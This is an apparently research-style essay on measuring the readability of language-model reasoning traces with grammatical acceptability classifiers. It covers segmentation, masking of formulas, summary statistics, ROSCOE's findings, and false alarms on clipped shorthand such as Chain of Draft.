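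A paragraph is too long a unit for a grammar score, because a classifier trained on CoLA is trained only on single sentences. Splitting at every line break is worse. In a box-counting trace from *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), one line introduces a subtraction from the total and ends with a colon, and the equation follows on the next line as "Neither = Total boxes - |P or Q|". Splitting there leaves an equation with no English verb, which a classifier may well mark as unacceptable although any reader can follow it. List numbers cause a similar problem. A rule that splits after every full stop followed by a space turns "2. Check the units" into "2." and "Check the units".

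*Reasoning Jury* (2026) splits a trace only where a sentence-ending mark comes before a blank line. This works better on code and long derivations, where lines rarely end in a full stop, and it would keep a colon and the equation after it together. An ordinary sentence splitter can then divide each paragraph. TextAttack, a toolkit for testing language models with altered text, has working code that splits a text into sentences and runs a CoLA classifier on each.

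A language model can split by meaning, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that its cuts vary between runs and that it may change the text while copying it. Such changes are a serious problem for a grammar score, because a model that turns "Paid 50, back 14" into a full sentence has removed the grammar being scored. The splitting prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires the pieces to join up into exactly the original trace, which a program can check. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), a program cuts the trace at sentence-ending marks and line breaks, and the model only decides whether each fragment starts a new step, so it never rewrites the text.

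Simple rules can split ordinary traces much as a model does. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning* compared a splitter based on transition words with GPT-5 Mini's segmentation of 545 traces. About 91.5% of the pieces matched, and nearly all the rest were too long. But each model needs its own list of transition words, and nobody tested the splitter on coding tasks. It might also fail on drifted text, where "so" and "now" may no longer mark a transition.

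### Formulas

Symbols in mathematical prose fill the same grammatical roles as words. In *Symbolic Informalization*, Ranta (2026) describes a grammar in which a term such as $x + y$ can stand where a noun phrase would, and a formula such as $x + y = z$ can stand where a sentence would. Aberdein's review of Mohan Ganesalingam's book *The Language of Mathematics* reports Ganesalingam's conclusion that words and symbols are too intertwined to analyse separately. A scorer that deletes the symbols therefore deletes subjects, objects and clauses.

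Take the invented sentence "If $n + 1$ is even, then $n = 2k + 1$." There are three ways to prepare it:

| Treatment | What the scorer receives |
|---|---|
| Delete the formulas | "If is even, then." |
| Replace each with a noun | "If Alpha is even, then Alpha." |
| Replace terms with nouns and equations with clauses | "If Alpha is even, then Beta equals Gamma." |

Deleting the math makes a correct sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with a noun fixes the first half but leaves "then" without a clause, so only the third version is correct throughout. YaLafi, a program that prepares LaTeX documents for grammar checkers such as LanguageTool, can handle displayed equations in any of these ways. By default, it replaces the equals sign with a word.

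Replacing a formula with a single noun still works surprisingly often. In *POS Tagging and its Applications for Mathematics*, Schöneberg and Sperber (2014) replaced each formula with a random string and used a program to predict its part of speech from the surrounding words. The program mostly predicted noun or adjective. In their example, "the Cauchy problem" is followed by a differential equation, which the program labelled a noun. That is reasonable because the equation names the problem, so an equals sign doesn't guarantee that a formula acts as a sentence. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) mentions another difficult case, "for all $x > 0$", where the formula both introduces $x$ and states that it is positive. Replacing that formula with a noun gives "for all Alpha", which is fine, but replacing it with a clause gives "for all Alpha exceeds Beta", which is not. Someone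 who doesn't want to parse every sentence could score both versions and keep the higher score, though this makes the scorer a little lenient.

The placeholder can also cause errors. "Formula" without an article looks like a learner's mistake, and "the formula" doesn't fit after another "the", so a capitalised name is safer. YaLafi's documentation advises against single letters, because a checker can't reliably determine whether "V." ends a sentence. YaLafi rotates through several placeholders and records each character's original position so that users can find the source passage.

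The main danger of masking is that it hides bad text. *MathGloss* (2023) has its parser treat everything between two dollar signs as one token, and acknowledges that this loses the formula's meaning. That hardly matters for the grammar of a textbook, but in a trace the strange text may itself look like notation. A program that masked anything full of symbols would replace "9♥-celled-at-t1-dig-⟸-needed-for-5♣", from the Mythos 5 card puzzle, with a single noun, and the passage would get a good score. It is safer to mask only what a mathematics parser can read, and to report how much of the trace was masked.

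### Code, tables, lists and other languages

Code blocks should come out before the sentence splitter runs, because their blank lines and full stops don't mark the ends of sentences. A compiler checks code better than any grammar tool does. If a sentence leads into a code block, a placeholder noun can complete it. Comments in the code may contain reasoning, but programmers write them in clipped English, so it makes sense to score them separately.

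Table cells aren't sentences either, and are best left out. List items are harder because many complete a phrase above them. The item "the sign of the root" is a fragment on its own, but it makes a good sentence when joined to the opening phrase "We still need to check:". Adding punctuation after a heading, as YaLafi's predecessor Tex2txt does, keeps the heading from running into the sentence below it. Another option is to keep a heading with the text it introduces. *SafeRBench* (2025) advises against making section titles separate pieces when dividing traces. When a model has done most of its reasoning in tables or code, the remaining prose may score well even if the trace is hard to follow, so the score should be reported with the share of the trace that was left out.

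An English classifier is likely to reject a good Chinese sentence, which would make language mixing look like bad grammar. For insertions of up to two words, YaLafi's multi-language mode puts a placeholder in the English sentence and checks the foreign words in their own language. Whole sentences can go to a classifier for their language, such as one trained on *RuCoLA* (2022), a Russian counterpart of CoLA. But the Russian and English classifiers are trained on different data, so a 0.7 from one needn't mean the same as a 0.7 from the other, and averaging them is risky.

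Language mixing should have a separate score. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports how often traces comply with the requested language, counted by sentence and by token. The two counts can differ widely. For one small model on school mathematics in English, compliance was 89% by sentence but only 38% by token. Numbers and symbols, which belong to no language, may explain much of that gap.

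### Scoring each piece

A classifier that scores a whole paragraph or trace at once may miss a faulty sentence. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in a different kind of classifier, one that judges whether one text supports another and was trained mostly on single sentences. For a whole document and a three-sentence summary, it gave a 91% probability that the document supported the summary, although one of the three sentences had no support. Comparing the texts sentence by sentence gave that sentence a support score of at most 0.04. RoBERTa, the usual encoder for acceptability classifiers, also accepts at most 512 tokens, and software often drops the rest without warning.

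Pieces well below that limit can still be too long. The sentences in CoLA's development set average 11 tokens and never exceed 35, according to *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, found that classifiers got steadily worse as sentences got longer, except for sentences of one to three words. *RuCoLA* found a smaller and less regular decline in Russian. A low score for a 60-word sentence is therefore weaker evidence than a low score for a 12-word one.

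Traces are full of short fragments like "Wait." and "Hmm, no.", which training on CoLA doesn't teach a classifier to judge. Attaching these fragments to the next sentence, or leaving out anything under four words, keeps them from dominating the overall score.

### Four summaries

After scoring, a trace is a list of numbers $p_1, \dots, p_n$, one for each sentence or step. There are four obvious ways to reduce it to one, given a cut-off $c$ below which a score counts as bad:

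- the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$;
- the minimum, $\min_i p_i$;
- the share of scores below $c$;
- the longest run of consecutive scores below $c$.

The mean is the usual choice, and *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses it for its grammar score. But the mean can rank a trace with garbled steps above one that is clear throughout, as two invented traces show. Trace A has 36 clear steps that score 0.95 and 4 garbled steps that score 0.05. Trace B has 40 clipped but clear steps that all score 0.80. The mean is $(36 \times 0.95 + 4 \times 0.05)/40 = 0.86$ for A and 0.80 for B.

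| Summary | Trace A | Trace B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.80 | B |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.80 | A |
| Share below 0.5 | 10% | 0% | A |
| Longest run below 0.5 | 4 if the garbled steps are together, 1 if they are all apart | 0 | A |

A reader can follow all of B but gets stuck in A, so the mean ranks them in the wrong order. It counts a small loss on every step the same as a total loss on a few. The other three summaries rank them correctly, but only because the clipped steps scored above both the garbled ones and the cut-off. If B's steps had scored 0.45, its share below 0.5 would be 100% and its longest run below 0.5 would be 40 steps. No summary can correct for a classifier that scores shorthand that low.

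*Grounding the Score* (2026) uses a geometric mean to rate reasoning about images. Scores near zero lower this kind of mean more heavily, so A gets 0.71 and B gets 0.80, which is the right order. But if the garbled steps had scored 0.20 instead of 0.05, A would get 0.81 and the order would be wrong again.

Using the minimum score makes sense in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses it for that reason, even though the mean did slightly better in its tests. The case is weaker for readability, because an unreadable step may belong to a line of reasoning that the model abandoned. A single classifier error can also determine the minimum. Laban and colleagues report a similar problem with their own simpler method, which is sensitive to extreme values that may be noise.

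Suppose a classifier wrongly scores one good step in ten below 0.5, and that its mistakes are independent. A clear trace of 40 steps then has a 98.5% chance of at least one bad score, so using the minimum would fail nearly every trace. The share of bad scores works only slightly better, because more than half of these clear traces would have four or more, and trace A has four. Four bad scores in a row would occur in only about one clear trace in 300. The true rate of such runs would be higher, since real mistakes probably cluster: a model that clips one line tends to clip the next. Even so, a run is better evidence of a garbled passage than the same number of scattered low scores.

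One stray "OK, so." with a good score in the middle of a garbled passage cuts the run in two. A moving average is less sensitive to a single sentence. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one for a different score, a model's confidence in its own tokens. They average it over overlapping windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens, then take the lowest window or the mean of the lowest tenth of windows. They argue that an average over the whole trace can hide a local breakdown, and their plots show that the mean of the lowest tenth separates right from wrong answers better than the overall mean does.

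Their accuracy figures are harder to interpret. On one set of competition problems, voting weighted by the overall mean was right 69.9% of the time. Voting weighted by the lowest tenth was equally accurate when they kept 90% of the traces, and its accuracy rose to 79.5% when they kept only the most confident 10%. They don't report the overall mean with the same filter, so much of the gain may come from the filtering.

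The size of the pieces affects all of these numbers. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that the usefulness of the lowest-tenth summary first fell and then rose as the groups of tokens got longer. In trace A, if the splitter lumps the four garbled steps into one paragraph, the share of pieces below 0.5 drops from 10% to 2.7% (1 in 37). If line breaks split each garbled step into three fragments, the share rises to 25% (12 in 48). Measuring the share of words in bad pieces, instead of the share of bad pieces, removes this effect as long as the scores don't change.

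The share of words below the cut-off and the worst window are more useful together than separately for finding passages that a reader can't follow, because together they distinguish a trace with scattered odd sentences from one that becomes incoherent in the middle. The 0.5 cut-off used here was chosen for convenience, and choosing a meaningful one would require readers' judgements.

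## What happened when reasoning chains were scored for grammar

In December 2022, Golovneva and colleagues, then at Meta AI, published ROSCOE, a suite of 18 automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. One is a grammatical acceptability score, which they compared with people's judgements of machine reasoning. ROSCOE remains the main direct test of whether such a score is related to the quality of an argument, though the text it used was very different from today's reasoning traces.

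The test is now dated because its model-written chains came from GPT-3 and a similar model of its generation, before developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Most of the chains are a few sentences long. One complete chain, answering a question about the sizes of two armies, is "6000-20000=14000 The answer is yes." These models made many mistakes but rarely wrote garbled text.

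### The score and how to read its results

ROSCOE's grammar score is the plain mean of the acceptability probabilities of the steps in a chain. The probabilities come from a classifier that Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer trained on CoLA in 2020 for a project on rewriting text in other styles. Golovneva and colleagues used the classifier unchanged, without training it on reasoning. They also included two scores for how predictable the text is to GPT-2. The rest of the suite compares the steps with the question and with each other to detect contradictions, repetition and irrelevant material.

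To find out which scores work, they calculated how well each one separates sound chains from flawed ones. Their measure is Somers' D, a correlation that uses only the order of the scores. Suppose three sound chains score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and two flawed chains score 0.85 and 0.70. There are six ways to pair a sound chain with a flawed one. The sound chain scores higher in five pairs and lower in one, so

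$$D = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

A tied pair would add nothing to the numerator but would still count in the denominator. D is 1 if every sound chain outscores every flawed one, −1 if every flawed chain outscores every sound one, and around 0 if the score doesn't help tell them apart.

The results show that a positive D means better chains get higher scores. The paper defines one of the two variables as the presence of an error, which, taken literally, would make D negative for a good scoring method. But in one set of mathematics solutions, the grammar score averaged 0.909 for intact chains and 0.854 for damaged ones, and the reported D is +0.392. If there are no ties, a D of 0.392 means that the intact chain scores higher in about 70% of the pairs.

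### Damaging good solutions on purpose

The first test bed consists of correct solutions from six existing datasets. Golovneva and colleagues used 12 rules to introduce errors into half of the solutions and left the other half unchanged. Within a single step, the grammar rule changes the tense of a verb, drops a verb or swaps words. Other rules repeat, remove or reorder steps, negate a step, or insert a step from an unrelated solution. Another replaces the names of things, and four more change the numbers or operations in a calculation.

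The grammar score detected the grammar errors, with a D of 0.86 on EQASC, a set of short explanations of everyday science, and 0.79 on the logic puzzles of ProofWriter. D was 0.60 on EntailmentBank, which has longer science explanations. It was only 0.39 on MATH and 0.36 on AQUA, which are both mathematics datasets. Formulas are a likely reason for the drop, since they make the scores of intact solutions vary for reasons unrelated to grammar.

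The classifier was unreliable on MATH, as two examples show. It gave 0.053, the lowest score in the set, to "One raise to any power be one, so our answer be 1". It gave 0.982 to a solution that was missing the verb "find" from its opening phrase, "To find the expected value". A reader can follow both. The first is more worrying for anyone who wants to flag unreadable reasoning, because the classifier was right that the grammar was bad, but the argument is still clear.

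Reordering the steps had almost no effect. On the four datasets where this was tested, D was between −0.05 and 0.05. A solution's grammar score is an average over its steps, so it doesn't depend on their order. The small nonzero values come from comparing reordered solutions to some problems with intact solutions to others. A better classifier of single sentences wouldn't detect reordering, but one that saw several sentences at a time might.

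The grammar scores also mostly failed to detect negation, which can reverse an argument with a single word. In EntailmentBank, for instance, the rule turned a correct conclusion into the claim that an animal whose population falls to zero "will not be extinct", which is as grammatical as the original. D for negated steps was 0.01 on ProofWriter and reached 0.22 on AQUA. On AQUA, none of the four changes to the arithmetic had a statistically significant effect.

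The score did better when the rule replaced the names of things, with a D of 0.72 on EQASC and 0.52 on ProofWriter. One altered EQASC chain, which begins "Most pupal steps go through larval stages after hatching", scored 0.258, the lowest in its subset. Golovneva and colleagues comment that the classifier also penalises text that sounds unnatural. The score is therefore somewhat sensitive to meaning, and can fall when the words in a sentence don't belong together, even though CoLA includes few such examples.

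They also looked for a cutoff that would work on every dataset and didn't find one. The scores usually separated damaged solutions from intact ones well within a dataset, but the whole range of scores shifted from one dataset to the next. For one of the scores based on meaning, a cutoff of about 0.95 suited EntailmentBank but would have flagged nearly every EQASC solution, damaged or not. They report that their other scores generally showed the same trend. A cutoff chosen on a model's arithmetic traces may therefore be useless on its traces about law.

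### Asking experts about GPT-3's reasoning

Errors introduced by rule are artificial, so the second test bed uses mistakes that models made themselves. It contains 965 reasoning chains answering questions from five datasets. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Golovneva and colleagues took existing chains from a 175-billion-parameter model. For the other four, they prompted GPT-3 with a few worked examples to write the chains.

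Five expert annotators then marked the flaws, because anonymous online workers had proved too inaccurate, even when paid more than 30 dollars an hour on average. The experts spent about two and a half minutes on each chain. They rated it from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for coherence, and answered yes-or-no questions about each step, covering errors such as faulty logic, missing information and bad arithmetic. For grammar, they judged whether the step's language was faulty or sounded unnatural.

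The coherence rating is the study's closest measure of how easy a chain is to follow. Its scale runs from "sounds like nonsense" to "easy to parse", and annotators could give a high rating to a chain that failed to address the question. But the rating's wording also mentions contradictions, so a readable chain could lose points for contradicting itself.

For the two ratings, a positive D means that chains with higher ratings tended to get higher grammar scores. For the errors, it means that chains without the error tended to score higher. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

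| Dataset | Quality | Coherence | Logic errors | Missing steps | Grammar errors | Chains with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | −0.134† | −0.159† | −0.264† | −0.184† | 0.298 | 4 of 200 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 0.220† | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.111 | 0.450 | 8 of 210 |
| ESNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.255† | −0.072 | 0.411 | 5 of 151 |
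| CosmosQA (everyday stories) | 0.093 | 0.189† | −0.013 | 0.051 | 0.386 | 8 of 195 |
| SemEVAL (common sense) | −0.076 | 0.014 | −0.215 | −0.144 | 0.517† | 6 of 209 |

On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, flawed reasoning chains tended to get higher grammar scores than sound ones. When one chain had a logic error and another didn't, the one with the error scored higher about 63% of the time. The same tendency appeared for chains with missing steps, common-sense errors, poor coherence or low overall quality.

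The scores based on predictability did even worse. On GSM8K, the D between the predictability of the whole chain and its overall quality was −0.33. Unlike SLOR, this measure doesn't correct for rare words, but the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to one classifier.

Notation may explain the scores. The GSM8K chains print each calculation twice, once between special marks, as in "5\*6\*4=«5\*6\*4=120»120 cubic inches". A chain that shows all its working contains a lot of this notation, and tools trained on ordinary sentences probably give it a lower score. A chain that skips the working looks more like prose and scores better. Replacing the calculations with placeholders and scoring the chains again would test this guess.

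The link between good grammar and bad reasoning on GSM8K did not hold on every dataset. On ESNLI, the relationship with logic errors was almost exactly reversed, and the logically sound chain scored higher in about 63% of pairs. Better chains on DROP and more coherent chains on CosmosQA also tended to score higher. The average D for coherence over the five datasets is 0.05, so in this kind of text the grammar score gave almost no reliable indication of whether a chain was easy to follow.

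### How much weight the numbers can bear

The grammar score has 52 results across the five datasets, counting every rating and type of error, and 10 are significant at the 5% level. If the score were unrelated to everything, two or three would be significant by chance. So some of the relationships are probably real, but it's hard to know which. Six of the 10 are negative, and five of those six come from GSM8K. Those five results aren't independent, because a chain with a logic error is also likely to get a low rating for quality and coherence.

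The 0.517 on SemEVAL measures how well the grammar score detected grammar errors. It also appears in ROSCOE's summary of results, which gives only the highest significant value for each group of scores and doesn't name the error it belongs to. A reader could easily take it as evidence that fluent chains on SemEVAL were better reasoned. The value also depends on six chains, each contributing a sixth of the result. If one that had scored below every clean chain had instead scored above them all, D would have fallen to 0.18.

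The other results for grammar errors are each based on four to eight chains, and none is significant on its own. But all five are positive, with an average of 0.41, and that would be fairly unlikely by chance (1 in 32 if positive and negative results were equally likely). Together with the results from the damaged solutions, this is decent evidence that the score measures roughly what experts mean by unnatural language. However, the score is not consistently related to the quality of the reasoning.

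That connection might be different in drifted traces. Only 31 of the 965 chains (about 3%) had a grammar error. When almost every chain is well formed, the grammar score varies mostly with notation, sentence length and topic, and there is little text with confusing wording for it to detect. The annotators presumably gave low coherence ratings for contradictions and leaps of logic, which a sentence classifier can't detect. The same classifier might do much better on a set of traces where a tenth of the passages looked like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". ROSCOE's results are evidence against using grammar to judge logic, but they don't show whether grammar scores can identify gibberish.

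### Where the idea went

Later researchers kept using ROSCOE but gave its grammar score little weight. Hegde, Fazli and Seifi (2025) used it in *ChartQA-X* to choose explanations of charts. They had six models that can read images explain the answers to 28,299 questions, in at most four sentences each. They then combined nine ROSCOE scores into a weighted total and chose the explanation with the highest total, subject to a check by the other models that it was correct. Grammar had a weight of 0.05 out of 1, while the four scores for how well an explanation matched the question and used its information had a combined weight of 0.65.

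With that weight, grammar could hardly affect the total. The six models' average grammar scores ranged from 0.922 to 0.960, a difference worth 0.002 in the total. Such a narrow range shows that there is little to measure when every model writes fluent English. GPT-4o had the lowest grammar score and the highest total, but this doesn't show that grammar is unimportant, because Hegde and colleagues chose the weights to favour content.

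Two other papers treat the score as one measurement among many. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) includes it among the attributes for evaluating models' explanations, but takes the lowest step score instead of the average. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) compares its own method with established ones, including ROSCOE. It uses GPT-2 and a small classifier trained on CoLA for the language scores.

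Grammar has disappeared altogether from some newer schemes. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the field's many criteria into four:

- groundedness: a step agrees with the facts in the question or the supplied evidence;
- validity: a step contains no errors of logic or calculation;
- coherence: earlier steps have supplied what a step needs;
- utility: a step helps to reach the right answer.

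Coherence has a narrower meaning here than in ROSCOE's rating. A step such as "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has explained where the 42 came from. Shuffling the steps of a good trace is an easy way to make it incoherent, and ROSCOE's grammar score couldn't detect that damage. Judging coherence is still partly subjective. In one collection of science explanations, some annotators treated "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, while others didn't.

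Dropping grammar makes sense if the aim is to find bad reasoning, and ROSCOE's results support the decision. But none of the four criteria covers whether a person can understand the wording. A trace in a private shorthand could satisfy all of them if whoever applies them can decode it. Researchers who adopt these criteria measure the argument and assume it is readable. That assumption was reasonable for GPT-3 but is less reasonable for a model whose traces have drifted from ordinary language.

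Today, another language model often applies the criteria. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. They tested nine models, some of them built for reasoning, including two small ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Ten people also rated traces without seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores. GPT-4o-mini was within one point of the human rating on 78% of 500 labelled samples, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73.

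Pathak and colleagues' results suggest that a general judge can notice degraded text without a grammar criterion. They looked at the traces in which each model was most confident. Phi-4-Reasoning answered slightly more of these correctly than a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 (79.3% against 77.1%), but its reasoning scored only 69.7 out of 100, against 88.5 for the other model. They attribute this to correct answers surrounded by "degenerate reasoning". However, the score doesn't show whether the problem was the wording or the argument. The judge's ratings for faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with each other, so they were nearly the same measure. The judge also saw the correct answer, which someone monitoring a model in use usually wouldn't have.

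No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a grammar or acceptability score against readers' judgements on traces from models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) comes fairly close, because it compares the language of traces from models trained in different ways. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks whether a trace has concrete intermediate steps, explicit calculations and a rich vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning improved all three. The paper reports that training with additional rewards did not preserve the traces' broader linguistic diversity. But a rich vocabulary doesn't necessarily make a trace readable, as GPT-5's "Ear illusions" suggests, and plain, repetitive wording is often easy to follow.

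## False alarms: clipped reasoning that a reader can follow

The MATH solution that ROSCOE's classifier scored lowest had bad grammar but a clear argument. False alarms like this are probably more common on current traces, because reasoning models often drop articles, subjects, forms of "be" and linking words but keep the words that carry the content.

Most of these omissions count as errors in the tools' training data. Error detectors trained on learners' essays learn to mark missing articles, and classifiers trained on linguists' examples also tend to penalize omissions. In *The syntax of registers*, Haegeman (2013) marks "Serves four people" as ungrammatical because an English clause with a tensed verb needs a subject, but readers accept the same words on a packet of soup.

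### Rules for leaving words out

A register is the variety of a language that people use for a particular purpose, such as writing recipes. Some registers of English allow omissions that would be ungrammatical elsewhere. Diarists drop subjects, recipe writers drop objects ("bring to the boil"), and headline writers drop articles.

Writers of diaries, recipes and headlines can drop words only in certain places. Diarists omit subjects only in main clauses, and not in questions. In Sylvia Plath's "Dreamt that I picked up a New Yorker", the first "I" is missing but the second has to stay. A recipe can omit the object in "bring to the boil" but not in "before you drain of pasta", because the object can be dropped only if the clause has no subject of its own. A headline can drop the article from the object alone, as in "A Beverly Hills housewife finds rare gold coin", but not from the subject alone,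 as in "Beverly Hills housewife finds a rare gold coin".

What people leave out depends partly on what the reader can work out. In 30 pages of Virginia Woolf's diary, the linguist Tabea Ihsane counted 111 omitted subjects, and only 53 of them were "I". A diarist can drop "I" without any earlier context, but can drop "he" or "she" only when the context has made clear who it is. Haegeman argues that what the reader can work out can't be the whole explanation, because Plath's second "I" is as obvious as her first.

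Readers sometimes prefer the clipped version. Lemke, Horch and Reich (2017), in *Optimal encoding!*, asked 74 people to rate invented German headlines on a seven-point scale. In one, Pope Francis supports "the project" or just "project" against child labour. On the whole, people preferred the headlines without the article. The preference was strongest when the verb made the noun predictable, which Lemke and colleagues measured by surprisal:

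$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 p(\text{noun} \mid \text{verb}).$$

A noun that follows its verb one time in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one that follows it one time in 1,024 has 10 bits. For the most surprising nouns, the preference disappeared. Leaving out the same articles would be a mistake in ordinary German prose. Whether a clipped line is acceptable therefore depends on the register, and a CoLA classifier has learned only the register of textbook examples.

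It isn't known whether reasoning models drop words by the same rules as diarists. If they do, a scorer could use those rules to tell ordinary shorthand from stranger text.

### One solution, written twice

Suppose a baker makes six trays of 12 rolls, gives some away, and sells the rest in bags at a market stall. Here is an invented five-step solution in full prose and in shorthand. The last column counts the fewest edits a strict corrector would need to make to the shorthand.

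| Full prose | Shorthand | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| The baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, so there are 72 rolls. | Baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, so 72 rolls. | 2 |
| She gives 12 to a neighbour, so she has 60. | Gives 12 to neighbour, so 60. | 3 |
| She packs them in bags of 5, so there are 12 bags. | Packs them in bags of 5, so 12 bags. | 2 |
| A bag is 3 euros, so 12 bags are 36 euros. | Bag 3 euros, so 12 bags 36 euros. | 3 |
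| The stall costs 10 euros, so the difference is 26 euros. | Stall costs 10 euros, so difference 26 euros. | 3 |
| **58 words, 0 edits** | **42 words** | **13** |

The shorthand needs 13 edits in 42 words, or 31 per 100 words, while the full prose needs none. Consecutive inserted words, such as "there are", count as one edit. For comparison, the Cambridge exam essays have about 11 errors per 100 tokens and a collection of beginners' essays has about 16, according to Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues' *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (2020). By this measure the shorthand is about twice as bad as beginners' English, although it has the same five steps and the same numbers as the full prose.

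All 13 edits insert words. Five add an article, two add a subject, three add a verb, and three add both a subject and a verb. The labelling program ERRANT sorts edits into "missing", "replacement" and "unnecessary" (*Towards Prompt Generalization*, 2025), and it would label all 13 "missing". By contrast, repairing the line "Ticket of wanted fifty, three under the so back ear, 14" would require replacing or removing words.

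### Error detectors on unfamiliar text

Tools trained on learners' essays raise false alarms even when every sentence is complete. Flachs and colleagues tested two leading correctors of the time on CWEB, a collection of paragraphs from randomly chosen websites that two experts had corrected. They had filtered out incomplete sentences, so shorthand can't explain the results. These are the figures for the better corrector:

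| Text | Sentences with an error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge exam essays by learners | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Essays by native-speaking students | 52% | 47% | 34% |
| Journal articles, mostly physics and mathematics | 36% | 14% | 13% |
| General websites | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| Government, university and similar websites | 25% | 17% | 16% |

About five of every six edits on the official websites were ones the annotators had not made. Precision was lowest on the journal articles, which is discouraging for scoring mathematical reasoning.

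Precision drops partly because errors are rarer, so the tool has more correct sentences it can wrongly change. When Flachs and colleagues varied the share of faulty sentences, precision changed a lot. But it also differed between kinds of text with the same share, so unfamiliar writing also causes false alarms. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Neural Grammatical Error Detection* (2016) reports a similar problem in an early neural detector, which marked correct technical words as errors because they were not in its training data.

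Scores based on probability also raise false alarms. Flachs and colleagues also tried a corrector that changes a word when GPT-2 assigns the new version a sufficiently higher probability. It changed "All types of work are callings to individuals" to "All types of work are called to individuals", which had a much higher probability under GPT-2. On the official websites, only 9% of this corrector's edits were right.

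Some of the supposed false alarms may have been reasonable, since the two experts often disagreed about which sentences had errors. Their kappa was 0.39 on the official websites and 0.44 on the others, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, that correctors are better than they appear when their edits are compared with an annotator's. Among the recent language models they tested, a fine-tuned GPT-4o did best. The models' patterns of correction across error types were very similar (a correlation of 0.947), so a vote among several models would probably leave most of their shared false alarms in place.

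### Shorthand that works for the model

In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step but use at most five words per step, and gave them a few handwritten examples. One problem asks how many lollipops Jason gave away if he had 20 and now has 12. The usual reasoning takes six numbered steps to explain the subtraction. The shortened version is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8", which is easy to follow but has no English grammar to score.

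| Task | Model | Full reasoning | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | GPT-4o | 95.4%, 205 tokens | 91.1%, 44 tokens |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8%, 190 tokens | 91.4%, 40 tokens |
| Dates | GPT-4o | 90.2%, 76 tokens | 88.1%, 30 tokens |
| Dates | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0%, 173 tokens | 89.7%, 31 tokens |
| Sports | GPT-4o | 95.9%, 29 tokens | 98.3%, 15 tokens |
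| Sports | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2%, 189 tokens | 97.3%, 14 tokens |
| GSM8K without examples | GPT-4o | 94.8%, 278 tokens | 84.4%, 76 tokens |
| GSM8K without examples | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.4%, 249 tokens | 65.5%, 74 tokens |

Models made about twice as many arithmetic mistakes with drafts as with full reasoning, so Xu and colleagues are generous there when they write that drafts match or surpass it. Without the examples, Claude's drafts were barely better than answering with no reasoning (61.9%). Models with about three billion parameters or fewer lost a lot of accuracy even with examples. Zoom's small model fell from 77.7% to 50.9%. Xu and colleagues suspect that training data contains too little writing in this style, so much of the lost accuracy may come from unfamiliarity.

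Dropping grammar seems to hurt accuracy less than shortening words. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested many prompts, including an instruction to ignore proper grammar. In one set of tests, GPT-4o scored 95.8% with 71 tokens under that prompt, compared with 92.8% and 266 tokens by default. The smaller GPT-4o Mini went from 94.6% to 91.0%. With a prompt to abbreviate words instead, GPT-4o Mini fell to 72.8% and used 121 tokens, compared with 76 when ignoring grammar. Abbreviations probably split into more tokens, as with DeepSeek's "Dg" for "Dog".

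These models are from 2024, but newer work also suggests that models can use clipped text. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) rewrote the earlier reasoning from ten DeepSeek runs in several styles and had the model continue from each version. Every continuation succeeded, including those from telegraphic and "ultra-telegraphic" versions. The model's later reasoning was also shorter, by a median of 30% after telegraphic versions and 27% after versions in compact full sentences. With only ten source runs, that three-point difference is too small to show that clipping the grammar helped.

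Developers can make reasoning traces much shorter without dropping articles or otherwise clipping the sentences. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a model trained to think less, which used 8,229 tokens per trace, compared with 12,643 for its base model. About 86% of the reduction came from cutting the thinking that the base model did after it had settled on its answer.

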